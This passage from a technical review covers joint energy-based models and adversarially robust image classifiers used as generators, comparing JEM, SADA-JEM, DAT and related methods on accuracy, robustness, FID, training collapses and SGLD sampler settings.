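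The accuracy also looks slightly less impressive beside that of an ordinary classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary classifier reached 83.4%, substantially more than the 75.0% for SADA-JEM with five steps. Larger images need more sampling steps, which Yang and colleagues say still limits the method on large-scale image collections.

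### Four runs, four collapses

Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained the original JEM on CIFAR-10. Grathwohl and colleagues had switched from 20 to 40 sampling steps when a run became unstable late in training. Knopov used 40 from the beginning. The two SGLD runs reached 92.88% accuracy with an FID of 44.46, and 92.45% with an FID of 45.02. The accuracy matches the original almost exactly. Image quality, measured by FID, is about six points worse, possibly in part because training ended early, though Knopov didn't test this.

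Two training runs ended early because the models collapsed, at epochs 116 and 122 of a planned 150. Two more runs, which replaced half of the noisy sampling steps with noiseless ones, collapsed at epochs 132 and 115. All four had trained normally for more than a hundred epochs.

Grathwohl and colleagues first described the suspected cause. They found that the buffer occasionally supplies a sample with far higher energy than the rest, higher even than that of random noise. That sample then affects the weights orders of magnitude more than any other example, and one such update can ruin the network. The generative loss probably makes this worse, because it falls without limit as LSE on the samples falls. Normally the next chains climb back to regions where LSE is high, which restores the balance, but a sample in a very low region may not get back within its allotted steps.

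Knopov's records fit this account. In the two runs that logged their final epoch, average LSE on the samples dropped from about 0.3 to about −38, while on the photographs it fell only to −0.6 and −1.0. So the trouble was with the samples. But Knopov didn't keep the per-batch records that could have identified the sample responsible, and describes the link as an association, not a demonstrated cause. However, the extreme pixel values that Yang and Ji observed can't have triggered these collapses, because Knopov's sampler forced every pixel back into its legal range at each step.

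Grathwohl and colleagues tried limiting the size of the weight gradients, limiting the energies, and ignoring examples with unusual energies. None of these stabilised training without harming the classifier or the images. A lower learning rate and more sampling steps helped but slowed training. Restarting from a saved model with a different random seed sometimes helped too. Yet Knopov's runs collapsed even though they used the larger number of steps throughout and the learning rate had already dropped to its lowest scheduled value, 0.000009.

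Yang and colleagues report that SADA-JEM is very stable, even with five steps. This is encouraging, but they developed SADA-JEM themselves, and Knopov replicated only the original method. Knopov thinks fully fixing the instability will require structural changes, such as replacing SGLD with the bounded, noiseless steps used in adversarial training.

### How much weight to give the density

JEM adds its two losses with equal weight, but they need not count equally. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven versions of each model, giving the density term a weight α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and the classification term a weight of 1 − α. The raw gradients of the two terms can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so α = 0.5 alone would not ensure that they had equal influence. The researchers therefore rescaled the density term before applying the weights, making its gradient as large as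 the classification term's.

Chang Ortega and colleagues wanted to know which balance makes a network's vision most like people's. Their six tests included judging how glossy a surface is, reproducing the spread of labels that people give to ambiguous photographs, and relying on the parts of a picture that people mark as informative. The best value of α was never at either end of the scale. It ranged from 0.3 for the informative parts to 0.8 for the spread of labels, and was mostly around 0.5 or 0.6. They proposed reasons for the differences between tests only after seeing the results.

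One test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. As α increased, the networks classified more of these pictures by shape, up to nearly 70% for the best mixed models. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. Applying SGLD to such a picture strengthened the preference for shape in models with α of at least 0.3, but had a negligible effect at α = 0. The density term seems to have taught the networks something about whole objects, which the sampler could then strengthen in the picture.

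The generated glossy surfaces generally looked more plausible as α rose, but agreement with human judgements of gloss peaked at an α of about 0.5. Choosing the model with the best samples would therefore not have given the one whose judgements were closest to people's.

For the larger photographs in ImageNet, Chang Ortega and colleagues made training feasible by using the compressed codes of a fixed autoencoder, then used its decoder to turn samples back into pictures. As with REVISE, some of the realism therefore comes from the autoencoder.

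### When the training is worth it

The main benefit of this training is that it gives a reason to treat the implied density as meaningful. In the "car" test of Grathwohl and colleagues, an ordinary classifier produced only noise, while JEM produced images with recognisable features of cars.

Whether that helps depends on which classifier needs explaining. If a bank already uses a network to decide on loans, training a JEM on the same data produces a second network, and samples from it show what the second network has learned. The method makes most sense for someone who can still choose the classifier. Even then, it may not work well on loan data, which is tabular. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have developed and tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, and how well they model tables is still unknown.

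Computation is a bigger obstacle than accuracy, at least with ten classes. Grathwohl and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one graphics processor for each model, and Knopov needed 27 to 31 hours on a newer one. Chang Ortega and colleagues allowed up to 36 hours for a CIFAR-10 model and four or five days for an ImageNet model. Images of handwritten digits are much smaller, but with 20 sampling steps per update, training still takes roughly 20 times as much computation as for an ordinary classifier. SADA-JEM seems a sensible starting point given the results so far, and using unaltered photographs in the density term adds almost no computation in any version.

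In a healthy run, the average LSE of the photographs stays close to that of the samples. In Knopov's runs, the difference was about −0.01 in the last stable epochs and between 36 and 38 at the collapse. After the first epoch, the largest weight gradient in an epoch never exceeded 32 while training was stable, then jumped to 75,000 or more. Test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. These numbers depend on the network and its settings, but sudden changes this large should be easy to spot in any run. A small difference in LSE doesn't prove that the density is right, because the photographs are compared only with samples from short chains.

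A collapse is hard to predict from the samples. Knopov's buffer contained recognisable objects by epoch 6 and still did at epoch 105, eleven epochs before that run collapsed. Because the failure can begin with a single batch, it is safer to record the LSE values and gradients for every batch, and to save the weights and the buffer regularly. Knopov saved a model every five epochs, which left a usable classifier from each of the four runs.

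## Sampling from adversarially trained classifiers

A classifier can generate recognisable images without any training as a model of its inputs, provided it has learned to withstand small hostile changes to them. Adversarial training takes each labelled photograph x, searches nearby for the alteration that most increases the classifier's loss, and trains on the altered image with the original label y. It minimises the average over the photographs of

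max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_θ(y|x + δ)

where δ is the alteration and ε is the largest size allowed. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few gradient steps and moves the image back to within ε of the photograph whenever a step goes too far.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarially trained classifiers to generate images. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class, drew a starting image from it, and took 60 gradient steps that raised the classifier's probability for that class. On ImageNet, these steps could move an image up to a Euclidean distance of 40 from its start, whereas the attacks in training had moved images by at most 3. The generated images looked realistic and varied, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

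Their explanation is that a classifier trained to ignore imperceptible changes can't rely on imperceptible patterns, so changing its prediction requires a visible change. But that change may be to something other than the object. One robust classifier of horses and zebras appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and as a result it did poorly at turning zebras into horses.

The robust classifier's ImageNet samples had a higher Inception score than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time (259 versus 233), but a far worse FID, another measure of image quality (36.0 versus 7.4). The Inception score is higher for images that a separate network classifies confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their samples are essentially adversarial examples. These often mislead other networks too, so they can easily get a high Inception score.

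### What an attack does to the logits

The cross-entropy for label y is LSE(f(x)) − f(x)[y], so an attack step pushes LSE up and the true class's logit down. Zhu, Ma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, focus on the true class's logit. They describe adversarial examples as images close to real photographs where this logit is low. Adversarial training raises it, and after many rounds it is high and nearly flat around the photographs. For an ordinary classifier, their plot around one photograph shows that the logit changes steeply and is highest some distance away, so gradient steps are likely to lead away from natural images.

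If this is right, adding random noise to the training photographs should have a similar effect but be less efficient, because random noise rarely points in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Zhu and colleagues tried three noise levels. With the weakest, objects in the generated images were hard to recognise. With noise three times as strong, cars, birds and ships became recognisable, and classification accuracy was almost the same.

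In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and found that the altered images had a higher LSE than the real ones. The classifier's implied density is therefore higher for these adversarial examples than for real photographs. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class usually lowered LSE.

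This suggests one way adversarial training might imitate a JEM. As shown earlier, a small training step on logits of 5, 3 and 2 raises LSE when the correct label is "9". If an attack has produced the same logits from an image of a 7, the step lowers LSE instead, by more than five times as much. Training would then lower LSE on successful attacks, much as a JEM lowers it on its samples. This tendency can't be very strong, though, because when Zhu and colleagues tracked the LSE of attacked images during adversarial training, the updates sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

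Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, make the comparison with JEM formal. A JEM's gradient compares real images and labels with pairs sampled from the model. If the training photographs stand in for the sampled images, this gradient becomes that of ordinary cross-entropy. Ordinary training thus never explores images outside the data, which is their explanation for its poor samples. If adversarial examples x̂ stand in instead, the gradient splits into two differences:

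∇f(x)[y] − ∇f(x̂)[y]

∇f(x̂)[y] − ∇f(x̂)[ŷ]

Here the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and ŷ is a label drawn from the model's prediction for x̂. The lower difference, averaged over ŷ, is the gradient that adversarial training follows. Wang and colleagues call adversarial training a biased form of maximum likelihood because it omits the upper difference.

The omission seems more serious than they suggest. The lower difference compares two logits of the same image, so any logit offset c(x) cancels. Only the upper difference, which compares the same logit at two images, can constrain the offset. The attack also depends only on class probabilities. In the one-dimensional example, the plain, true and shifted pairs of logits therefore have the same adversarial loss for every ε, although only the true pair has the right densities. Adversarial training may improve the implied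 density through how it changes the weights, but a low adversarial loss is not evidence that it has.

Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by climbing the class probability, which doesn't depend on the offset. Wang and colleagues compared that method with two others on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Climbing the class probability gave an FID of 56.7, climbing the class's logit with added noise gave 56.3, and climbing the logit plus LSE, the objective in Goemaere's loss, gave 55.9. These differences are tiny, so the images' quality probably comes mostly from the class probabilities, which robust training does constrain.

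More robust classifiers don't reliably generate better images. Mirza and colleagues found that attacks changed the energy less in more robust classifiers. But among classifiers trained against attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the one with 49% accuracy under attack had an FID of 72, while the one with 71% had a worse FID of 97. Among classifiers trained against changes of limited Euclidean size, the newer, more robust type had the better FID, 31 compared with 45.

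### Dual Adversarial Training

To constrain the offset, training needs a term that depends on LSE. Zhu and colleagues added JEM's own density term, with SGLD, to a form of adversarial training. This lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 60.9 to 38.2, about the same as JEM's, at an accuracy of 85.2%. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, replaced SGLD as well. One step of their method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), goes as follows:

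1. Take a labelled photograph with heavy augmentation, attack it within ε, and compute the cross-entropy on the result.
2. Take another photograph with light augmentation, and a starting image from an unrelated collection.
3. Choose a label y′ at random and move the starting image T steps towards it, each time adding η · ∇f(x)[y′] / ‖∇f(x)[y′]‖.
4. Compute the density loss, −log σ(LSE of the photograph) − log(1 − σ(LSE of the moved image)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).
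5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

Dividing by the length of the gradient gives every step the same length η, however steep the logit is. The steps include no noise, and nothing limits how far an image can move in total. Yin and colleagues call the moved images contrastive samples. The density loss is the binary cross-entropy for distinguishing photographs from contrastive samples, with LSE as the only logit.

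Like JEM's generative loss, this loss raises LSE on photographs and lowers it on samples, but it multiplies the gradient by 1 − σ(LSE) for a photograph and by σ(LSE) for a sample. Both factors are 0.5 when LSE is zero. For a sample with an LSE of −38, about the average in Knopov's collapsed JEM runs, the factor would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the sample would have almost no effect on the weights.

Yin and colleagues found that sampling from all classes together, as JEM does, often made DAT diverge, so they choose a class for each contrastive sample.

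Adversarial training of the label term also appears to stabilise the density term. In a test on ImageNet, the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the image stayed bounded with adversarial training and grew by orders of magnitude without it. Yin and colleagues support this with a theorem that equates adversarial training with a penalty on how strongly the network amplifies small changes, but the theorem assumes a loss that measures the size of the logits. With cross-entropy, adding the same steep function of the image to every logit could make their gradients large without changing the loss, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

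Training has two stages. The first is plain adversarial training, which can be skipped by starting from a published robust classifier. The second adds the density loss and freezes any batch normalisation statistics, because updating them made that loss oscillate. On CIFAR-10, the first stage lasted 300 epochs and the second 26. Yin and colleagues estimate that the two stages require between 1.05 and 1.56 times as much computation as plain adversarial training. They repeated training with five random seeds in each of three settings, and none of the 15 runs diverged.

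### Accuracy, robustness and image quality

The main comparisons include RATIO, an earlier method by Augustin and colleagues. RATIO also adds a training term for images from an unrelated dataset. It alters these images to make the classifier as confident as possible, then trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. This is meant to help the classifier recognise out-of-distribution images, which RATIO usually does better than DAT on CIFAR-10. The extra term depends only on class probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the offset.

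Robust accuracy in the table is the percentage of test images that the classifier still gets right under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The attacks may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 3 on ImageNet, whose images here are 256 by 256 pixels.

| Data | Training | Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
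| CIFAR-10 | SADA-JEM | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.5% | 31.93% | 9.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 92.23% | 76.25% | 21.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 40 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 50 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| ImageNet | Plain adversarial | ResNet-50 | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
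| ImageNet | DAT, T = 30 | ResNet-50 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ImageNet | Plain adversarial | ConvNeXt-Large | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet | DAT, T = 110 | ConvNeXt-Large | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

On CIFAR-10, DAT generates images at least as good as SADA-JEM's and is more than twice as accurate under attack, but it loses about four points of accuracy on unperturbed images. More contrastive steps improve the generated images but lower accuracy further. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the drop in accuracy reaches nine points.

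As in SADA-JEM, the choice of augmentation affects sample quality. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, adding the density loss to plain adversarial training lowered FID from 33.0 to 15.4. Using light augmentation for the photographs in that loss lowered it to 9.1.

The ConvNeXt-Large comparison favors DAT because the plain classifier was trained against changes with a limit on each pixel but tested against changes with a limit on Euclidean distance. Against the kind of attack it was trained for, its robust accuracy was 59.4%. A version of DAT trained for the same attack reached 57.9%, with an FID of 4.11. The plain classifier's FID of 44.46 is also a little misleading. Yin and colleagues searched for the best number of sampling steps for each model, and for this one it was zero, so the FID is that of the unaltered starting photographs.

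An FID of 3.29 is still remarkable for a classifier. It is slightly better than the 3.60 of LDM-4-G, a well-known diffusion model, although the best generator in the same comparison scored 1.73. Yin and colleagues chose the saved DAT model with the best FID in each case, so DAT's figures are favourable. On ImageNet, DAT also made the class probabilities less trustworthy. For one large network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 34.7 percentage points.

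### Counterfactuals from photographs

Yin and colleagues also used DAT to alter real photographs. They moved CIFAR-10 training images towards other classes by gradient steps, capping the total Euclidean change at a series of limits up to 10. For each limit, they recorded the classifier's average confidence in the target class and the FID between the altered images and real photographs of that class. They did the same with RATIO and an ordinary classifier.

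RATIO reached a confidence of 0.89 with a budget of 8 and an FID of 43.18. DAT reached a similar confidence with a budget of 4 and an FID of 25.53. DAT therefore needed half the change, and its results were closer to real images of the target class.

In one example, DAT had misclassified a photograph of a deer, giving "bird" 72% and "deer" 9%. A change of size 0.5 put "deer" slightly ahead, at 38% against 35%, and a change of size 3 raised it to 99%. Such a series can help explain a mistake because it shows which features had to be stronger for the network to classify the image correctly.

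Matching the methods by confidence is reasonable but imperfect, since each method's confidence comes from its own classifier. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.4 percentage points for RATIO and 1.7 for DAT, so a confidence of 0.89 may not mean the same thing for both. FID compares the counterfactuals with real photographs, so the experiment tests how plausible they are, although Yin and colleagues call them faithful.

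### Where the data lie, but not how densely

Even perfect DAT training would not recover the data density, as Yin and colleagues explain themselves. Suppose the network can represent any function, the training data are unlimited, and the contrastive steps always find the image with the highest LSE anywhere. Let M be σ(LSE) at that image. No photograph can exceed M, so the density objective, which is the negative of the density loss, can be at most

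log M + log(1 − M)

The network achieves this value only if σ(LSE) equals M for every photograph. The expression is largest at M = 1/2, where LSE is zero. So in the ideal solution, LSE is zero and p_θ(x) is constant across the support of the data, meaning everywhere data occur at all. The exponentials of the logits then sum to one, so each logit equals log p(y|x).

For example, suppose all 7s fall into two regions of equal volume, one for plain 7s and one for 7s with a crossbar. The plain region contains 90% of the 7s and the crossed region 10%, and every image in either region is certainly a 7. The logit for 7 is log 1 = 0 throughout both regions, and exp(0) = 1. If we ignore everything outside these regions, the implied class density is the same in both and gives each a probability of 50%. A perfect sampler would therefore return crossed 7s five times as often as people write them. In a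 JEM that fitted the data exactly, the logit would on average be log 9, or about 2.2, higher for plain 7s.

The guarantee outside the support is also weak. At the ideal solution, LSE only has to be no higher there than on the data, so some images that never occur can have the same LSE as real ones. In practice, DAT's LSE was almost always higher for CIFAR-10 photographs than for uniform noise. But it was higher for CIFAR-10 photographs than for photographs of house numbers only 80% of the time, while the largest class probability was higher 96% of the time.

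Yet DAT's samples are varied and have a low FID. Yin and colleagues suggest that taking a limited number of steps works as a sampler in practice, because different starting images lead to different samples. If so, the proportions among the samples depend more on the procedure than on the density. If 85% of the starting images happen to lead to plain 7s, 85% of the samples will be plain 7s, which is close to the true 90% even though the implied density gives them 50%.

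Several details support this reading. DAT's sampling steps add no noise, so all the variety within a class comes from the starting images. For the CIFAR-10 model with T = 50, sampling takes 35 steps of length 0.2, so a sample is at most 7 units from its starting image. Yin and colleagues mention that starting from photographs leaves traces of the background in the samples. When they started both training and sampling from random noise instead, accuracy and robustness were about the same, but FID rose from 7.57 to 12.0.

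Mirza and colleagues sampled from one robust classifier, keeping the density the same and varying only the starting point. FID was 357 when sampling started from random noise, 65 when it started from a Gaussian fitted to each class, and 97 when it started from random mixtures of each class's main patterns of variation.

EB-JDAT, the method in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps JEM's density term and SGLD sampler and adds two terms. The first is the usual adversarial training loss on the labels. For the second, the method searches near each photograph for an altered version with high energy, then trains the network to lower that energy towards the photograph's own. The second term is close to the comparison between two images that plain adversarial training omits.

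Matching the energies seems to help a great deal. In a version built on JEM++, adversarial training of the labels alone collapsed at epoch 41 and gave an FID of 173.5, which may be partly due to the collapse. Adding energy matching prevented the collapse and reduced FID to 42.6. Adding JEM's density term as well reduced it only a little further, to 39.7.

The best version of EB-JDAT, built on SADA-JEM with a Wide ResNet-28-10, reached 90.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 66.30% under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. The robust accuracy isn't comparable with DAT's 74.65%, because these attacks could change every pixel value by 8/255, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. JEM, for example, has a robust accuracy of 40.5% under the attacks used for DAT and 4.3% under these. FID is easier to compare, and DAT's is far better, although only EB-JDAT's density term is meant to model the full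 density of the data.

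## Drawing the samples: starting points, step size, noise and number of steps

SGLD draws an image from the implied density of class y by repeating one update:

x ← x + (α/2) · ∇f(x)[y] + noise of variance α

The gradient is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and each pixel gets its own normally distributed noise. The noise keeps the chain from climbing to a peak of the logit and staying there, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The method has "stochastic gradient" in its name because statisticians devised it for gradients estimated from random subsets of a dataset, but the gradient of a classifier's logit is exact.

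The samples converge to the implied class density if α shrinks slowly towards zero while the number of steps grows without limit, but this can take very long. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) analyses schedules in which α falls as a power of the number of steps. In the best of these schedules, both α and the error of averages taken over the chain fall in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

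In practice, most people keep α fixed. Song and Kingma consider the resulting error typically negligible when α is small, and a Metropolis–Hastings test, which accepts or rejects each move with a suitable probability, can remove it. The error is easy to calculate for a standard normal distribution, whose log density has the gradient −x. With α = 0.1, the update is x ← 0.95x plus noise of variance 0.1. The variance of the chain settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 1.026, so its standard deviation is about 1.01 instead of 1.

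### The usual settings and their temperature

Most work on images uses samplers that depart from the formula above. Grathwohl and colleagues multiply the gradient by 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a multiplier of 1, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would ruin an image with pixel values between −1 and 1 in a single step. Their reason for departing from the formula is roughly that, at the proper ratio, the noise overwhelms the gradient in any step large enough to be useful.

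The departure changes what the chain samples from. Call the gradient's multiplier g and the noise's standard deviation σ. The update is then a correct SGLD step, with α = σ², for the density proportional to exp(f(x)[y]/T), where

T = σ² / (2g)

T is the effective temperature, and the correct sampler has T = 1. The JEM settings give T = 0.0001/2 = 0.00005, so in the limit of small steps the chain targets the implied class density raised to the power 20,000. If one image has a logit of 5.000 and another 5.001, the implied density is 0.1% higher at the second image. Raising the density to the power 20,000 makes it about 485 million times higher there.

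On the standard normal with a multiplier of 1, each step moves the chain to zero and adds new noise, so the samples have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1. (The small-step formula predicts 0.007, but a multiplier of 1 is too large for that formula to be accurate.) In 784 dimensions, the samples lie about 0.28 units from the peak instead of about 28, so the sampler is almost an optimiser.

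| Source | Gradient multiplier | Noise | Temperature | Steps | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grathwohl and colleagues, training | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 20 per update | buffer, 5% fresh noise |
| Altmeyer and colleagues, after training | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 500 | fresh noise |
| *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 100 | fresh noise |
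| Nijkamp and colleagues, short runs | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | fresh noise |
| Nijkamp and colleagues, convergent runs | 0.00011 | 0.015 | 1 | 500 per update | stored chains |

The main bias in Altmeyer and colleagues' settings comes from noise that isn't matched to the step size, so their remark that a small step causes negligible bias doesn't apply to those settings.

JEM training also uses the cold sampler. If the chains converged, the density term would fit p_θ(x) raised to the power 20,000 to the data, rather than p_θ(x) itself, while the cross-entropy term uses the same logits at a temperature of 1. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* makes the temperature explicit by defining its density as exp(f(x)/T), with a small T chosen in advance. A classifier can't simply do the same, because dividing its logits by 0.00005 would push nearly every class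 probability to 0 or 1.

Knopov's measurements look consistent with this. At the best checkpoint of one JEM run, the average LSE of CIFAR-10 photographs was only 0.054 higher than that of house-number photographs, which the network was not trained on. At a temperature of 1, that gap corresponds to a density about 6% higher, a tiny difference for images made of 3,072 numbers. At the sampler's temperature, it corresponds to a difference of about 1,080 in log density.

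So a JEM's implied class density, taken strictly as exp(f(x)[y]), may be nearly flat. If it is, a chain that samples from it correctly could return nearly random pixels, even though the same network gives recognisable cars at the usual settings. This is an inference from the settings, but it is a reason to run a few chains at T = 1 before calling the usual samples "what the model has learned".

A classifier with accurate densities would have the opposite problem. Grathwohl and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to their training images, so a pixel that is always black in the data would have a normal density with that standard deviation. Near the peak of this density, a gradient step with a multiplier of 1 would overshoot, multiplying the pixel's deviation from the peak by about −1,110. The usual settings therefore only work on logits much flatter than true log densities.

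Sampling images at T = 1 is possible, though. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend a noise level close to the spread of the data in its narrowest direction, about 0.015 for images of 32 by 32 pixels scaled from −1 to 1. With careful tuning, they trained networks whose long chains still gave realistic images. These networks model unlabelled images and aren't classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether a JEM could be trained this way without losing accuracy.

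### Short-run sampling

Short-run sampling avoids the heavy computation of convergence by giving convergence up. Every chain starts from the same noise distribution, runs for the same fixed number of steps, and stops long before it converges. During training, these unfinished images serve as the model's samples. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* treats the procedure from noise to final image as the generative model, and discards the density after using it to guide the chains. Its justification is that training matches certain averages of network features between the generated and real images, whether or not the chains converge.

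A network trained with more steps per chain learns smaller gradients, so each step is shorter. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient length along the chain was 7.78 with 5 steps and 0.49 with 100. The total path, which is this length multiplied by the number of steps, was between 39 and 49 units in all six settings tested. Nijkamp and colleagues explain that when the noise is low, training scales the gradients so that the chain just covers the distance from the starting noise to the data. Adding steps during training therefore doesn't help the chain explore.

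FID fell from 213 with 5 steps to 64 with 100, but only part of that drop came from the extra steps. Training with few steps required adding more noise to the training photographs, and that noise alone makes the samples worse. When both runs used equally noisy photographs, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered FID from 183 to 133, and going from 50 to 100 lowered it only from 68 to 66.

A short-run image also depends on the starting noise, which no longer matters once a chain has converged. Gradually blending two starting noises produces a smooth series of faces between the two results, and one can search for the noise that reproduces a given photograph. The image also depends on when the chain stops. For a network trained with 100 steps, faces became oversaturated when the chains were run for longer.

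A realistic 7 produced by a short sampling run therefore depends on the starting point and stopping time as well as the network, and is weak evidence of where the implied class density is high. A network may not have one best setting, since *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* reports that the best SGLD settings change during JEM training.

### Where the chain starts

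Starting from fresh noise requires the fewest assumptions about the answer, but it is the slowest option. For convergent training, Nijkamp and colleagues needed about 20,000 steps per update from noise, and 500 when they continued stored chains. The slowness is plausible because, with noise of 0.015 per step, a pixel that only drifted at random would need about 4,400 steps to move one unit, half its range.

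A JEM's replay buffer contains finished samples that can be used without running the sampler again, and Grathwohl and colleagues computed their image scores directly on it. They argue that this is exactly the same as drawing new samples from the model, because the buffer's chains also began as uniform noise. Knopov's results contradict this. For one trained network, the buffer had an FID of 44.5, while 10,000 new images generated from noise in 1,000 steps had an FID of 52.9.

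Chain length probably doesn't explain the gap. At 40 steps per round, a chain in Knopov's buffer lasts about 800 steps on average. But those steps are spread over roughly four epochs, during which the weights keep changing, so many slightly different networks contribute to each image in the buffer. When evaluating explanations, Altmeyer and colleagues ignore the buffer and start from noise so that they can treat every classifier alike. That also seems the right choice for describing one particular set of weights.

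The buffer also mixes chains of different ages, and age can determine what an image shows. In the JEM runs, young chains showed frogs and old chains showed cars. Grathwohl and colleagues suspect a quirk of stored chains that couldn't occur if all chains had the same length. They also found that cars had the highest p_θ(x) of any class, and that the 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars. This suggests a simpler reason, since at a temperature near zero, a chain that runs long enough should drift towards whatever has the highest density.

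Fixing the class stops the drift towards frogs, but a similar drift could occur within a class. In each class, the generated images with the highest density had a centred object on a white background, while those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds. A long, cold chain for "car" might therefore return mostly cars on white, even if other backgrounds had plenty of probability under the implied class density.

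Starting from real data is faster still. *TabEBM* (Margeloiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates extra rows for small tables by adding a little noise to real rows of a class and running SGLD from there. The density for each class comes from a separate classifier that distinguishes the class's real rows from artificial points placed far away. This is a sensible way to enlarge a dataset, but the samples are weak evidence about the density, because a chain that barely moves from a real row will produce realistic rows under almost any density.

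Sampling can also start from the factual. Altmeyer and colleagues start their counterfactual search there, but they use optimisation and add no noise. If an SGLD chain starts at a 9 and stops early, the result may keep much of the 9. This is desirable in a counterfactual, but it means that the result is not an independent draw from the density of 7s.

### Pixel limits and categories

The update doesn't keep pixels within their legal range. *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023) reports that only about half of its JEM training runs finished, and that in the others the sampler's output grew without bound. Clipping every pixel after each step, as Knopov did, prevents this. The published short-run code clips only when it saves a picture, so its chains can leave the range without the saved pictures showing it.

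Clipping can make samples pile up at the limits of the allowed range. In the one-dimensional example with "plain" logits, the logit for "high" is x, so its gradient is always 1. With x limited to the range from −10 to 10, a correct sampler lands within one unit of the upper limit about 63% of the time. With the JEM settings, each step adds about 1 until the chain reaches 10, and clipping then returns it to 10 practically every time, so all the samples end up identical. In images of digits, many pixels belong at the limit because the background is uniform, but in a colour photograph, a large share of pixels at the limits suggests that clipping is shaping the image.

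In tabular data, a gradient step can change a categorical value to one that matches no category, such as 0.7 for a housing status of "owner". *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* uses SGLD for the numerical columns and Gibbs sampling for the categorical ones. Gibbs sampling takes one column at a time, computes the model's score for every category with the rest of the row held fixed, and draws a category from the resulting probabilities. If the target logit is 2 for "owner", 1 for "tenant" and 0 for "other", the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

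These draws are exact at a temperature of 1, so the numerical columns also need matched noise, or the two kinds of column would follow different densities. For columns with very many categories, some samplers use gradients to choose promising changes. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) compares its training method with several of these samplers.

Across 29 datasets in the tabular study, the energy-based models, including JEMs, classified competitively but generated less realistic rows than the other families of models. The sampler may not be the cause, since one version's density was trained without any sampling.

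### A sampler with half the noise

Knopov tested whether a better-motivated sampler, predictor-corrector sampling, would improve JEM. It comes from methods that learn a series of densities for data blurred with increasing amounts of noise. Sampling begins with the most blurred density, where a chain can move easily between kinds of image, and ends with the sharpest. A predictor step moves the image to the next noise level, and a corrector step then adjusts it to that level using ordinary Langevin sampling.

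The theory depends on that series because the length of the predictor step is proportional to the difference in noise variance between neighbouring levels. A JEM has one density and one noise level, so the difference is zero and so is the predictor step. Gradually lowering the sampler's noise wouldn't fix this, because it would raise the same density to higher and higher powers. The theory requires densities of blurred data, which JEM training doesn't provide.

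Knopov therefore replaced the predictor with a plain gradient step. This variant amounts to SGLD with noise added only in every other step, which halves the effective temperature again. Starting from fresh noise, with 1,000 gradient calculations per image, it reached an FID of 57.8, against 52.9 for SGLD. SGLD had the better FID with all three random seeds, but all the images came from one trained network. The missing noise is a plausible cause, but Knopov didn't test this. Less noise doesn't always give worse images, because DAT samples without any and has a much better FID.

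Knopov also compared how well the samplers help networks recognise images from other datasets, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one. Networks trained with the variant averaged 0.708 and those trained with SGLD 0.702, a smaller difference than between the variant's two runs. When the samplers instead refined test images before scoring, the differences stayed below 0.007 and neither sampler scored consistently higher. Two training runs per method are too few to establish that the samplers are equivalent. Knopov estimates that this would take about 12 runs each, or 680 hours on one graphics processor.

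### What to record

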